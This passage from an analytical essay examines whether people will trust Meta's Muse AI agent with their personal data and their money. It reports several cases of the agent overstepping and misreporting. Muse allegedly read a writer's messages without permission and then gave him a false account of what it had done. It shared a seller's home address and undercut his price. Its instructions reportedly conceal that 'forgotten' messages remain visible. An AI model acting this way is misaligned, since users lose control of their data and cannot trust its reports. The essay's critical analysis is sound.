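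Muse should be a good test, because Meta is the most distrusted of the large brands in the table and asks users for a lot of sensitive data. *Can Meta be trusted with user data to power its AI agents?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how users get more out of the agent when they share more of this data, such as bank records and health information, and how Meta ran a publicity campaign to reassure them. More than 10 million people still set up Muse within six weeks.

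That is good evidence that Meta's reputation hasn't made the product fail, but we can learn very little from it about people who distrust the company. In Morning Consult's survey, 17% of American adults trusted Meta AI a lot. That is about 46 million people, more than four times the number of Muse's early users. Another 21% trusted it somewhat, bringing the total to about 100 million. Muse could therefore become ten times as popular in the United States even if nobody who distrusts Meta used it.

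## Privacy: what the agent must know, and whether worry about it changes behaviour

Someone who trusts Meta may still not want its agent to read her bank statements. The second half of the third premise is that such worries won't stop people from giving an agent what it needs. Pew found that 71% of American adults expect AI to make people's personal information less secure. Since 49% use chatbots, at least 20% of adults (71% + 49% − 100%), or about two in five chatbot users, expect this and use one anyway. But an agent needs much more information than a chatbot, which mostly gets what people type into it.

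### Why an agent needs so much

Suppose Tom asks his agent to arrange a dinner with his old friend Priya. The more the agent can see, the better it can do this, but the more it also learns that has nothing to do with the dinner.

| What the agent can see | How it helps with the dinner | What else the same access exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request | Suggests some restaurants | Very little |
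| Calendar | Finds a free evening | Job interviews, therapy sessions |
| Email and messages | Finds out that Priya doesn't eat meat | Whatever friends and relatives have written to Tom |
| Bank account | Keeps to what Tom usually spends | Debts, donations, pharmacy purchases |
| Health records | Avoids food that interferes with his medication | Diagnoses |
| Camera and microphone in his glasses | Recalls a restaurant he liked the look of | The conversations of people around him |

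Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that Muse is most useful when people connect it to their email and to systems such as their car or home. Zuckerberg's promise of an agent that understands "everything you care about", which Ortutay quotes, would require most of the kinds of access in the table. Fried (2026), in *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy*, calls a superintelligent personal agent essentially useless unless people feel able to turn over their emails, finances and health data. That is a little too strong, since an agent with access only to a calendar can still do useful work. But the tasks Zuckerberg talks about most, such as managing someone's health or money, need access to the most sensitive data.

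Combining sources also reveals things that no single source does. A pharmacy purchase and a clinic appointment may each mean nothing alone, but together they can suggest a pregnancy. The five kinds of access in the table form ten possible pairs.

Facebook has collected data on its users for two decades, mostly as a by-product of what they did on its apps and partner sites. It guessed their interests from likes and clicks, and a wrong guess usually meant a badly chosen ad. An agent reads people's letters and accounts, keeps what it learns in one place, and acts on it. The agent is better for privacy in one way, because its user must connect each account deliberately and so has a chance to refuse.

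### The privacy paradox

The "privacy paradox" is the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how little they do to protect it. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), by Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, reports an example from a 2014 project that offered every MIT undergraduate $100 in bitcoin; 3,108 students signed up. The economists asked participants for some friends' email addresses, and offered about half the participants a free pizza to share with those friends. The pizza offer roughly halved the number who protected their friends by giving invalid addresses, and it worked even on students who had said they cared about privacy.

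In the same experiment, many students also picked whichever digital wallet came first on the list, even if another better suited their stated views on privacy. Students who read reassuring but irrelevant information about encryption became less likely to take steps that would have hidden their transactions. Meta's publicity about privacy could have a similar effect on people who never check which protections they have.

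If this account is right, people will give an agent access to whatever it asks for, as long as each request takes one tap and brings a small, immediate reward. They might grow more worried with each request and still agree.

But giving away a friend's email address for pizza is very different from giving a company access to one's bank account. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that there is no paradox, because people state general attitudes but make choices about particular risks. Sharing one fact with one company doesn't show that someone puts a low value on privacy.

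*Online Privacy Concerns and Privacy Management* (2017), by Lemi Baruh, Ekin Secinti and Zeynep Cemalcilar, combined 166 studies from 34 countries. It found that people who worried more about privacy used online services somewhat less, shared less and did more to protect themselves. But worry didn't predict whether people used social networks. That exception favours Meta, but it may not apply to Muse, because friends keep people on social networks and don't yet keep them on Muse.

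### Weighing benefit against risk

Another explanation is that people share their data when they judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. Researchers call this the privacy calculus. It can explain why someone lets an agent see her calendar but not her medical records.

Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein tested how consistently people make this trade-off in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013). They offered 349 shoppers at a mall a choice between an anonymous $10 gift card and a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could link to the shopper's name. Among shoppers who received the anonymous card first and could exchange it, 52% kept it, giving up $2 for privacy. Among those who received the $12 card first, only 10% exchanged it for the anonymous one.

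Both groups faced the same two outcomes, so a stable preference for privacy would have produced about the same split. People did weigh money against privacy, but they gave privacy much more weight when they already had it.

The privacy calculus predicts that people will share more with an agent as long as the benefits grow as fast as the risks, and that they will refuse the most sensitive access first. A serious data breach could quickly change that balance. Meta released Muse before its private mode, so early users start with the less private version, like the shoppers who received the $12 card. The gift card experiment suggests that fewer of them will switch to the private mode than would have chosen it at the outset. But the experiment involved small sums and shopping records, and people may be more careful with their medical history.

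### Digital resignation

Nora Draper and Joseph Turow gave a bleaker explanation in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019). Digital resignation is their term for what people feel when they want to control what companies know about them but believe they can't. These people share their data without having concluded that the exchange is fair. Draper and Turow also argue that companies encourage this feeling, for instance with soothing language and jargon-filled policies.

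Their best evidence comes from *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users that they ran with Michael Hennessy. It found that 84% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that 65% had come to accept that they had little. It classed the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned. People who knew more about how marketers use data were more likely to accept discounts in exchange for theirs, so ignorance can't fully explain why people make that trade. The 58% figure is probably somewhat high, because people tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them.

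An agent that asks for much more personal information could still do well at first among resigned people, since many of them assume that companies already know everything. But they would refuse if somebody offered them an effective way to do it. Apple offered one in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most estimates put the share who agreed well below half. In February 2022, Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year.

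That suggests that people do care about privacy. But refusing took a single tap and the apps kept working as before, whereas someone who refuses an agent access to her email loses much of the agent's usefulness.

These accounts probably describe different people, or the same person at different times, and all of them are consistent with 10 million people setting up Meta's Muse. Meta could tell them apart by looking at what users do. If worried users connect their bank accounts as often as everyone else, that supports the paradox. If people readily connect calendars but hold back health records, they are weighing benefit and risk. A rush to the private mode would suggest that many early users had only tolerated the standard version.

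### When the agent reads a friend's message

Priya has no say in which accounts Tom connects to his agent. Suppose she emails him that she would love to have dinner, but has started treatment for depression and may leave early. The agent reads the message because Tom gave it access to his email.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory of privacy in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), and later in the book *Privacy in Context*, that fits this case well. She argues that privacy requires information to flow in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it, even if it isn't kept secret. A patient tells her doctor things she wouldn't tell her employer, and the doctor may pass them to a specialist but not to the employer. Nissenbaum describes any flow by five features, and changing one of them can be enough to break the norms of the setting.

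| Feature | Priya writes to Tom | Tom's agent reads the message |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Priya | Priya |
| Sender | Priya | Tom, by connecting his email |
| Recipient | Tom | The agent, on a company's computer |
| Type of information | Her treatment | Her treatment, and whatever the agent infers from it |
| Terms on which it passes | In confidence, between friends | Tom's settings and the company's terms |

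Only the subject of the information stays the same, and Priya doesn't know that anything has changed. In Nissenbaum's theory, these changes create a presumption against the new practice. A company can overcome that presumption by showing that the new practice serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did.

The case for letting Tom's agent read Priya's message is quite good. His email provider already stores the message, and few people object to that. People who write to a chief executive expect an assistant to read the letter. If the agent uses what it read to book a quiet table, it helps Tom to be a considerate friend. It is much harder to justify the agent keeping a permanent record of Priya's health and drawing on it two years later, when she and Tom are arguing about a loan. A rule that only allowed or banned reading would not distinguish between these uses.

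Norms also change, which is a difficulty for the theory. If agents become common, Priya may come to expect software to read everything she writes, and one could then argue that the flow fits the norms of friendship. Nissenbaum tries to avoid this by judging new practices against the values of a setting as well as its habits. That helps here, because Priya could get used to the agents without anyone asking her.

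### How Muse protects its users' data

Meta gives each Muse user a separate virtual machine, which no other user's agent is supposed to be able to reach. Sheasha describes how Meta divided this machine into two parts. Muse runs in one, where it handles emails and web pages that may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. The other part holds the safety software and the user's passwords, which Muse can use without seeing them. A program called Sentinel checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet. According to Meta, users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any, and they can look through a record of everything it has done.

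These measures protect people mainly from outsiders and from Muse's own mistakes. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) cites 404 Media's reporting that Meta's engineers found a flaw that would have let users break into the database behind Muse, and rushed out a fix just before the launch. A Meta employee told 404 Media that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Meta does offer outsiders rewards of up to $300,000 for finding such flaws.

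Meta runs the separate machine, so it doesn't keep Meta out. Some data also leaves the machine so that Meta can run the model and monitor the system's performance. By default, Meta may also use people's interactions with Muse to train its models. Many people stay with a default, as the retirement plan that enrolled new employees automatically showed, so this default probably matters more to most users than anything in the machine's design.

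The promised Muse Confidential VM is meant to block Meta's access as well. WIRED reported that Meta developed it with Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the encrypted messaging app Signal. It would rely on sealed hardware known as a trusted execution environment. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* defines such an environment as one that keeps data from the system's administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

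But Meta could claim to use sealed hardware and not do so. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker points out that someone who doesn't trust a computer's owner has no reason to trust the owner's word about this either. The answer is remote verification, or attestation, which generally works like this:

1. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip.
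2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a checksum of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the checksum with a secret key that only a genuine chip holds.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the checksum with that of the program the company has published.
4. If they match, the phone sends its data or keys. If not, it refuses.

A matching checksum proves only that the machine is running the published program, so somebody still has to check what that program does. Meta plans to let selected security firms inspect the source code regularly. It will also publish the program in machine-readable form and keep a public log of versions, which would make it hard to secretly give one user an altered version.

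Meta already uses the same kind of hardware for AI features in WhatsApp. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 issues there, eight of them severe enough that attackers might have got around the privacy guarantees. One lesson was never to trust data that the checksum doesn't cover, such as a settings file that a program reads when it starts, because an attacker could change the file without changing the checksum. Audits are meant to get such flaws fixed, so the result counts partly in Meta's favor. A harder problem is that Meta owns the computers. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack they called TEE.fail, in which someone who could attach under $1,000 of equipment to a server could extract secrets from sealed hardware.

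Even so, this design would be a much stronger protection than a promise, though it would have drawbacks for Meta. Barczentewicz's *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, which discusses a related feature for private chats, notes that such a design makes it harder to personalize advertising and to run any safety system that relies on people reviewing flagged conversations. He thinks Meta was right to accept both drawbacks, though he called outside verification of that feature "still partial".

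Muse's confidential version was not yet available in early October, a month after the launch, and Meta was aiming to release it by the end of the year.

### What the agent works out for itself

Encryption determines who can read a file, but it doesn't limit what the agent writes in it or does with it. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analyzed Muse's internal instructions, which users can find among the agent's files. The instructions direct Muse to infer goals that a user has "not said out loud" and to notice which kinds of prompting work. One example is a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m.

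An agent that knows this could help someone stick to an exercise plan, or sell him a coat when he is tired. Preventing Meta from reading the file wouldn't determine which of these the agent does, because Meta would still write its instructions and train the model.

Muse's instructions also describe agents on many machines teaching each other through "shared lessons", after removing names and other identifying details. Meta replied that it uses this information to improve the product and doesn't pass it directly between users' machines. Removing names protects the user whose late-night habits produced a lesson, but it doesn't stop the agent from using that lesson to persuade similar users more effectively.

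A Meta spokesperson also told TIME that people stay in control of their Muse and can always tell it to forget things. But Muse's instructions direct it not to tell users that their original messages may remain visible in the chat after it "forgets" something. This looks like a small example of what Draper and Turow describe, a reassuring control that does less than its name suggests. Meta does let users read these instructions, and few technology companies are as open.

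The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objects to the word "agent" because it may suggest a duty to work in the user's best interest, which EPIC says is far from today's reality. Calli Schroeder made this point in October in EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, and also wrote that many people suspected Muse of being another way for Meta to collect data. The training default gives that suspicion some support, but Meta's plan to lock itself out of the data counts against it.

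### People who never signed up

Every hour, Muse updates its files on the user and the people in the user's life. TIME found that the files record how the user met each contact, what they have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in a social group. Wilkins reports that Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher who extracted the instructions and shared them with WIRED, said Meta was trying to know users "like a friend, which is honestly pretty creepy".

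Meta didn't dispute these findings. Its spokesperson replied that Muse remembers what matters most to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share". The reply is accurate, but Priya had no say in Tom's choice to share her message. The confidential version would keep Meta from reading the page about her, which she would presumably welcome, but Tom's agent would still write it.

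Avoiding Muse does little to keep a person out of these files. About 3.7% of American adults had set up Muse by late October. If Priya corresponds with 50 people, and each has that chance of being a user, the probability that at least one of them is comes to

1 − (1 − 0.037)⁵⁰ ≈ 85%.

Counting only daily users, who were 0.9% of adults, gives about 36%. Both figures are rough, because users tend to know one another and some never connect their email. But agents could hold information about most people long before most people use one. That also weakens the motive to refuse, because someone who avoids Muse to protect her privacy gives up its help and gets only part of the protection she wanted. She may decide she might as well sign up.

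A complaint in September showed how much a company can piece together from other people's posts. Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reports that Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself singing in the car with one of her two young daughters. Meta AI on Facebook then showed her the suggested question "Who's the child passenger?" When Robins clicked on it, she got the names of both girls, and further suggestions led to their ages. She had never published the names on that account. Most of the information seems to have come from relatives, including a grandmother who had posted a picture of one of the girls as a newborn.

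This was Meta's older assistant, not Muse, so it isn't evidence that Muse's protections failed. As Fried notes, some of the new privacy options don't apply to people who use Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram. Robins was also using her own account, and a stranger might have received a less complete answer. But contextual integrity explains well why she was horrified, even if she could already see every post. A grandmother shares a birthday photo with family and friends, but Meta AI turned years of such posts into a profile of two children and offered it beneath a video.

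### Glasses and recorders

Glasses and other wearable recorders will capture many more bystanders, including people who have never written to the user. At its annual product event in September, Meta introduced devices that can listen to their wearers' interactions all day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta looks to reassure AI users it can be trusted*). It also announced that it would process data from its AI glasses on sealed hardware (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*).

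Confidential processing protects the wearer from Meta, but it doesn't give the person across the table a way to say no. Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, told Fried that it doesn't solve the problem of putting "embedded surveillance systems out into the world". Google has tried to protect bystanders directly. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) presents glasses with indicator lights and a feature that redacts faces. A light at least lets people know they may want to stop talking. Redacting faces protects someone less if her friends would recognize her voice or story.

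Worry about privacy does change behavior in the case of Meta's glasses, though it often comes from bystanders rather than the people wearing them. Bell (2026), in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, reported in July that online criticism was affecting how owners wore their glasses and whether they wore them at all. An agent that reads email doesn't draw the same reaction, because other people can't see that its user has one.

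## Letting an agent act: money, decisions and growing capability

An agent with access to its user's email and bank account can answer messages and spend money. The fourth premise is that people who let today's agents do such things will keep accepting agents as they become far more capable. Nobody has yet lived with an agent that surpasses people at most mental tasks, so the evidence must come from how much people let current agents do and how they react when software makes mistakes.

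### A scale of delegation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers who studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale of automation. It runs from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. Five levels are enough for a personal agent.

| Level | What the agent does | Example: a flight |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends something and leaves the rest to the user | Lists three flights |
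| Preparation | Does everything except the last step | Fills out the booking form |
| Approval | Finishes the task once the user says yes | Shows the price, then pays |
| Standing permission | Acts alone within limits agreed in advance | Buys any direct flight to Denver under $250 |
| Discretion | Decides what needs doing and reports afterwards | Sees a wedding invitation and books the trip |

One agent can work at several levels at once. Muse needs the user's approval to buy something or send an email, but Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* notes that it does some "low-risk" tasks without asking. According to Axios, Muse's Sentinel program allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. A user who picks "always allow" for a type of action gives Muse standing permission for it.

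Anthropic has moved further away from asking users for approval. An October update to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions in most Claude apps would no longer ask the user about each action. Instead, an automated check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. This amounts to standing permission, except that the company set the limits and applied them by default.

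### What people say they would hand over

Estimates of how many people would let AI shop for them run from 11% to 80%. Much of that range comes from pollsters asking about different levels of delegation.

In a survey by the trade publication Vogue Business, 31% of respondents said they would outsource shopping to an AI agent that understood their taste and purchase history. Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, adds that 72% would not share their card details. This appears to be the same survey described in Hogan Lovells' *Key takeaways from Vogue Business “The Future of AI” webinar*, which covered just over 250 consumers and focused on fashion and retail. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

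When the research company Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 American consumers in January, willingness to let AI make the purchase decision was highest for things like household supplies, at only 11%. One might expect people to hand over buying dishwasher tablets more readily than buying clothes, partly because many people enjoy choosing clothes.

The 80% comes from Omnisend, which sells marketing software. HomePage News' *Survey Foretells Future of Brands Marketing to AI Agents* reports that openness to AI tools handling the checkout rose from 34% to 80% in a year. An agent can handle a checkout after its user has chosen the product and agreed to the price, so people could welcome this and still refuse what Gartner asked about. The sample also looks unusual, because 38% had already bought something inside ChatGPT. If that were true of American adults generally, it would include nearly all of the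 44% who told Pew they use ChatGPT.

The research company Forrester asked online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada how much they would let an AI agent do when shopping. Many would let it recommend and compare products, and some would let it fill a shopping cart, according to *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*. But three-quarters were uncomfortable with an agent that completes the purchase and pays on its own, even within spending limits they had set. Similarly, 65% of British adults surveyed by the advertising group Dentsu were uncomfortable with AI buying things for them, Salivio (2026) reported in *Britons wary of AI making shopping decisions for them*.

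The size of a purchase seems to affect people's trust in agents only slightly. In *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption*, Russell cites an American survey in which 39% trusted agents with everyday purchases and 34% were comfortable with larger ones. Exploding Topics, which tracks consumer trends, asked how much people would let AI spend on its own. The most common answer was $0, and the median was $50.

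General statements of trust don't carry much weight beside these answers. Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, covers a survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which 74% of respondents said they trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend, but only one in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without approval. (Perhaps they have unreliable friends.)

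People are cautious about AI and money even when it only gives advice. Gallup and the financial firm Edward Jones surveyed 5,075 American adults aged 21 and over in March and April 2026, and published the results in August. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that three-quarters had sought financial guidance in the past year. Of these, 18% had used AI, or about 14% of all adults surveyed. About three in ten had at least some confidence in AI's financial expertise, including 3% who had a great deal, while 79% had at least some confidence in that of human advisers.

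But people don't always use the sources they trust most. Only 32% of those who sought guidance went to a professional adviser, while 73% did their own research online, a gap that ABC News' *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (2026) attributes partly to cost. Among people under financial stress, 14% used an adviser and 21% used AI, compared with 60% who used an adviser and 15% who used AI among people content with their finances. Someone who can't afford an adviser is comparing an agent with a search engine, so the agent doesn't have to be very trustworthy for them to prefer it.

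The average purchase on Muse was over $200, four times the median limit that people gave in the Exploding Topics survey. The two figures are compatible because Muse users see the total and approve it. Meta has also reduced users' risk through the payment service Link, which gives Muse a single-use card number instead of the real one and covers some lost or damaged goods. These protections address some of the concerns of the 72% in the Vogue Business survey.

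Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports research in which shoppers turned down about six in ten products that AI assistants suggested. Not every refusal means the assistant made a mistake, since someone who looks at five coats and buys one has turned down 80% of them. But an agent that bought its own first choice would often buy something its user didn't want.

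### How people react to mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, is the best-known account of how errors affect trust in software. In its first experiment, 361 people used facts from business school students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Participants chose whether to stake their bonus on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model. Before choosing, some had watched the model make 15 practice forecasts and seen the true results.

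About two in three people who had not seen the model at work bet on it, compared with only about one in four who had. The model made mistakes, but people's own forecasts were worse on average, so most who rejected it gave up money. People also lost confidence in the model faster than in human forecasters who made similar errors.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst and colleagues, 2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Participants were told that the model's predictions of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In a later experiment, about seven in ten used the model even when they could adjust its forecasts by only 2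 points.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore seemed to find the reverse of aversion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They showed 202 people a photograph of a man and asked them to guess his weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Half heard that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

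weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds would therefore have lowered the guess by 9 pounds in response to the algorithm and by 6 in response to other people.

The two findings are fairly consistent. Logg's participants never learned whether the advice was right, and the people in Dietvorst's experiment who mostly bet on the model hadn't learned whether it was right either. People tend to start out willing to rely on an algorithm and become less willing when they see it make mistakes. In one of Logg's experiments, however, national security professionals gave less weight to the algorithm's advice than amateurs did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

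That pattern would hurt any company whose agents make visible mistakes. But participants in these experiments dealt with a formula for half an hour, and someone who works with an agent for months may learn where it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the best evidence on this, examined how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes software. New users let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%, even though they must have seen plenty of errors.

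Users kept paying attention as they gained experience. Those with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. The more experienced users seem to have stopped checking each step beforehand and started watching for trouble, as most managers do with an employee they have come to know.

This is encouraging for Meta and its rivals, but there are reasons for caution. People who disliked Claude Code had probably left long before their 750th session. Programmers can usually test and undo what an agent wrote, but users can't take back an email it has sent to their landlord. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic recorded among its business customers, while finance and online shopping accounted for a few percent each.

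The approval button may also protect people less than it appears to. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, expects Muse's users to click through its requests without reading them, because people use an agent to escape busywork. If they do, the agent will act largely at its own discretion, even though users formally approve its actions.

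### When an agent goes too far

Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, was exchanging messages with his podcast co-host about the new iPhones when Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Aten remembered choosing not to give Muse access to his messages, and that Muse gave him a false account when he asked what it had done.

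Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputed this, saying that such access is "entirely opt-in" and that a user has to turn on two separate settings. Aten says he turned on neither (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*). Either Muse got past its limits or a professional technology writer couldn't tell what he had permitted, and neither is reassuring. Apple announced new controls for agents on Macs soon afterwards, though it didn't name Muse.

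In one undisputed case, Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, messaged him, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb knew none of this. On another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set.

Robb later realized that he had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to Marketplace. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing his address. On the scale, he had given standing permission while believing he had kept approval. A more capable model might have guessed what he wanted, but part of the problem was the wording "always allow" on the settings screen.

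OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

Other accounts are favorable. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff described how Muse helped him with work and vacation plans and warned him when he might have forgotten something. On his first day with it, Muse found an important email he had missed and drafted a reply, which it sent after he edited it. Ulanoff called handing over his data a significant "leap of faith". Editing the reply gave him the kind of control that made Dietvorst's participants more willing to use an imperfect model.

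These stories can't show how often agents go wrong, and even a very low failure rate would produce a steady supply of them. Muse had about 2.5 million daily users in mid-October. If each user had it do one thing a day, and one action in a million went as badly as the keyboard sale, there would be two or three new cases every day, and people who had never used an agent would read about them.

Some people are put off just by hearing about the danger. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News that he would love an agent's help but doesn't trust any of the commercial ones with his email or bank details (*Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, 2026). Robb, who had a stranger at his door, was more forgiving. He disconnected Muse from most of his apps but told Grantham-Philips he would consider turning it back on, and he has since been trying a rival agent. He reviews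 gadgets, though, so he is hardly typical.

### Whether willingness grows with capability

Better agents should make fewer mistakes, and the experience of Anthropic's staff suggests that people respond by supervising them less. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People also supervise agents less as they get used to them. Vishal Shah, who runs AI products at Meta, told Engadget that users have to get "more and more comfortable" with giving Muse access. A capable agent may also persuade its user to grant it wider permissions.

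The benefits should grow too, although some of them come at other people's expense. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied one such benefit in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves. When they could give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, no more than 16% chose full honesty. Some people may like delegating because an agent will do things for them that they would be ashamed to do themselves, but a buyer dealing with that agent has less reason to welcome it.

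All of this may happen slowly. Forrester points out that Apple Pay, which requires far less trust than an agent, took more than a decade to reach one in four US online adults.

Growing capability also gives people reasons to be less willing to let agents act, mainly because they lose the ability to check what the agents do. Among Anthropic's business customers, a human had some part in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic says this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. So people hand over more as the work gets harder, but in part because they have no good way to keep control of it.

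A little arithmetic makes the difficulty clearer. Let *p* be the chance that an agent makes a serious error, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the share of such errors its user would catch by checking, and *c* the cost of checking in time and trouble. Checking is worthwhile only if

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

A better agent makes fewer errors, so *p* falls. Its work is also harder to follow, so *d* falls too. But *L* rises, because people give the agent more important tasks. Checking can therefore stop being worthwhile just when an error would do the most harm.

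### A household's savings

In *Will AI agents like Muse mean the end of personal finance?*, The Investor (2026) expects that agents could soon run every part of people's financial lives and that this will create new vulnerabilities. Suppose Lena and Marc have an agent managing their $40,000 in savings. The table shows their situation at three levels of agent capability, using invented but plausible numbers.

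| | Today's agent | As good as a good adviser | Better than any adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Finds a better savings account | Manages savings, pensions and taxes together | Manages everything, for reasons they can't follow |
| Gain per year | $1,200 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Chance of a serious error per year (*p*) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss from such an error (*L*) | $400 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
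| Average loss per year (*p* × *L*) | $20 | $50 | $40 |
| Share of errors they would catch (*d*) | 90% | 40% | 5% |
| What checking saves per year (*d* × *p* × *L*) | $18 | $20 | $2 |

Today's agent tells its user that another bank pays three percentage points more interest. The user can confirm this on the bank's website in ten minutes before approving the transfer, and will probably notice if the agent has overlooked a penalty for early withdrawal. Most people who are comfortable with online banking could accept this arrangement, which is close to what Muse offers now.

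An agent as good as a human adviser would make dozens of decisions a year. Lena and Marc might give it standing permission to move up to $2,000 at a time, and look over its report each month. They could learn little about the quality of its decisions from their results. If the agent steered them into funds that cost an extra 1% a year, they would lose $400 a year, but the loss would be hard to see because shares can easily push savings like theirs up or down by $6,000 in that time.

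People accept the same uncertainty when they hire a human adviser, partly because many advisers have a legal duty to act in the client's interest. But "There's no AI that is a fiduciary," the financial planner Bobbi Rebell told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News). Unless legislators change that, an agent as skilled as a human adviser would lack one of the main reasons people trust advisers. In a survey for TD Bank, 62% of Americans trusted AI to provide honest and reliable information, but only 18% would trust it to make financial recommendations autonomously, according to American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*. Nearly half said that human review would make them more confident.

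With the most capable agent, Lena and Marc do better on average by handing over everything. It earns them four times as much as today's agent, the average loss is only $40, and checking saves them just $2 a year. Many people would accept those terms, but a sensible couple could also refuse, because losing all their savings is much more than a hundred times as bad as losing $400. A risk of 1 in 1,000 each year adds up to about 3% over 30 years.

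They would also have no way of knowing that the risk is 1 in 1,000. If it were really 1 in 100, they would still have a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without trouble, so decades of good service would hardly distinguish a very safe agent from one ten times as dangerous. People learn about small, frequent errors from everyday use, such as a badly chosen restaurant, but very little about rare disasters. A company with a million such customers would learn the true figure within months, since it would see either about 1,000 ruined households a year or about 10,000. Lena and Marc would have to rely on the company to publish the figure, or on someone with the power to make it do so.

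Extrapolation from today's agents is weakest here. People have been willing to let an agent spend $200 when they can see the total and say no, and Dietvorst's experiments suggest they are willing largely because they have a say. A far more capable agent could still ask for approval, and people might still feel in charge as a result, but neither they nor anyone else could take their approval as a sign that the decision was good. People may not mind. Patients let surgeons make decisions they can't assess, though surgeons are licensed and answer to colleagues and courts.

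Dependence makes it harder to tell why people keep using an agent. After five years, Lena and Marc may have forgotten which accounts they have and why. If they then came to doubt the agent, they might keep it only because taking over from it would be difficult, and the company would still count them as loyal customers.

An agent that can outdo any financial adviser could perhaps also do Lena's job in the accounts department of a furniture company. She might go on using an agent after losing her job to one, like the bookkeeper whose employer replaced him, but she might well vote for a candidate who promised to restrict agents.

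## Whether people accept that companies hold the control

Lena and Marc might be delighted with their agent and still dislike that a company can change it overnight. The fourth premise assumes that people who accept capable agents will also accept company control of them. Zuckerberg gives the public a reason to accept that control by presenting Meta's plan as the safest way to handle superintelligence.

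### The balance-of-power argument

His argument in the Meta essay goes roughly like this:

1. People want different things, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone.
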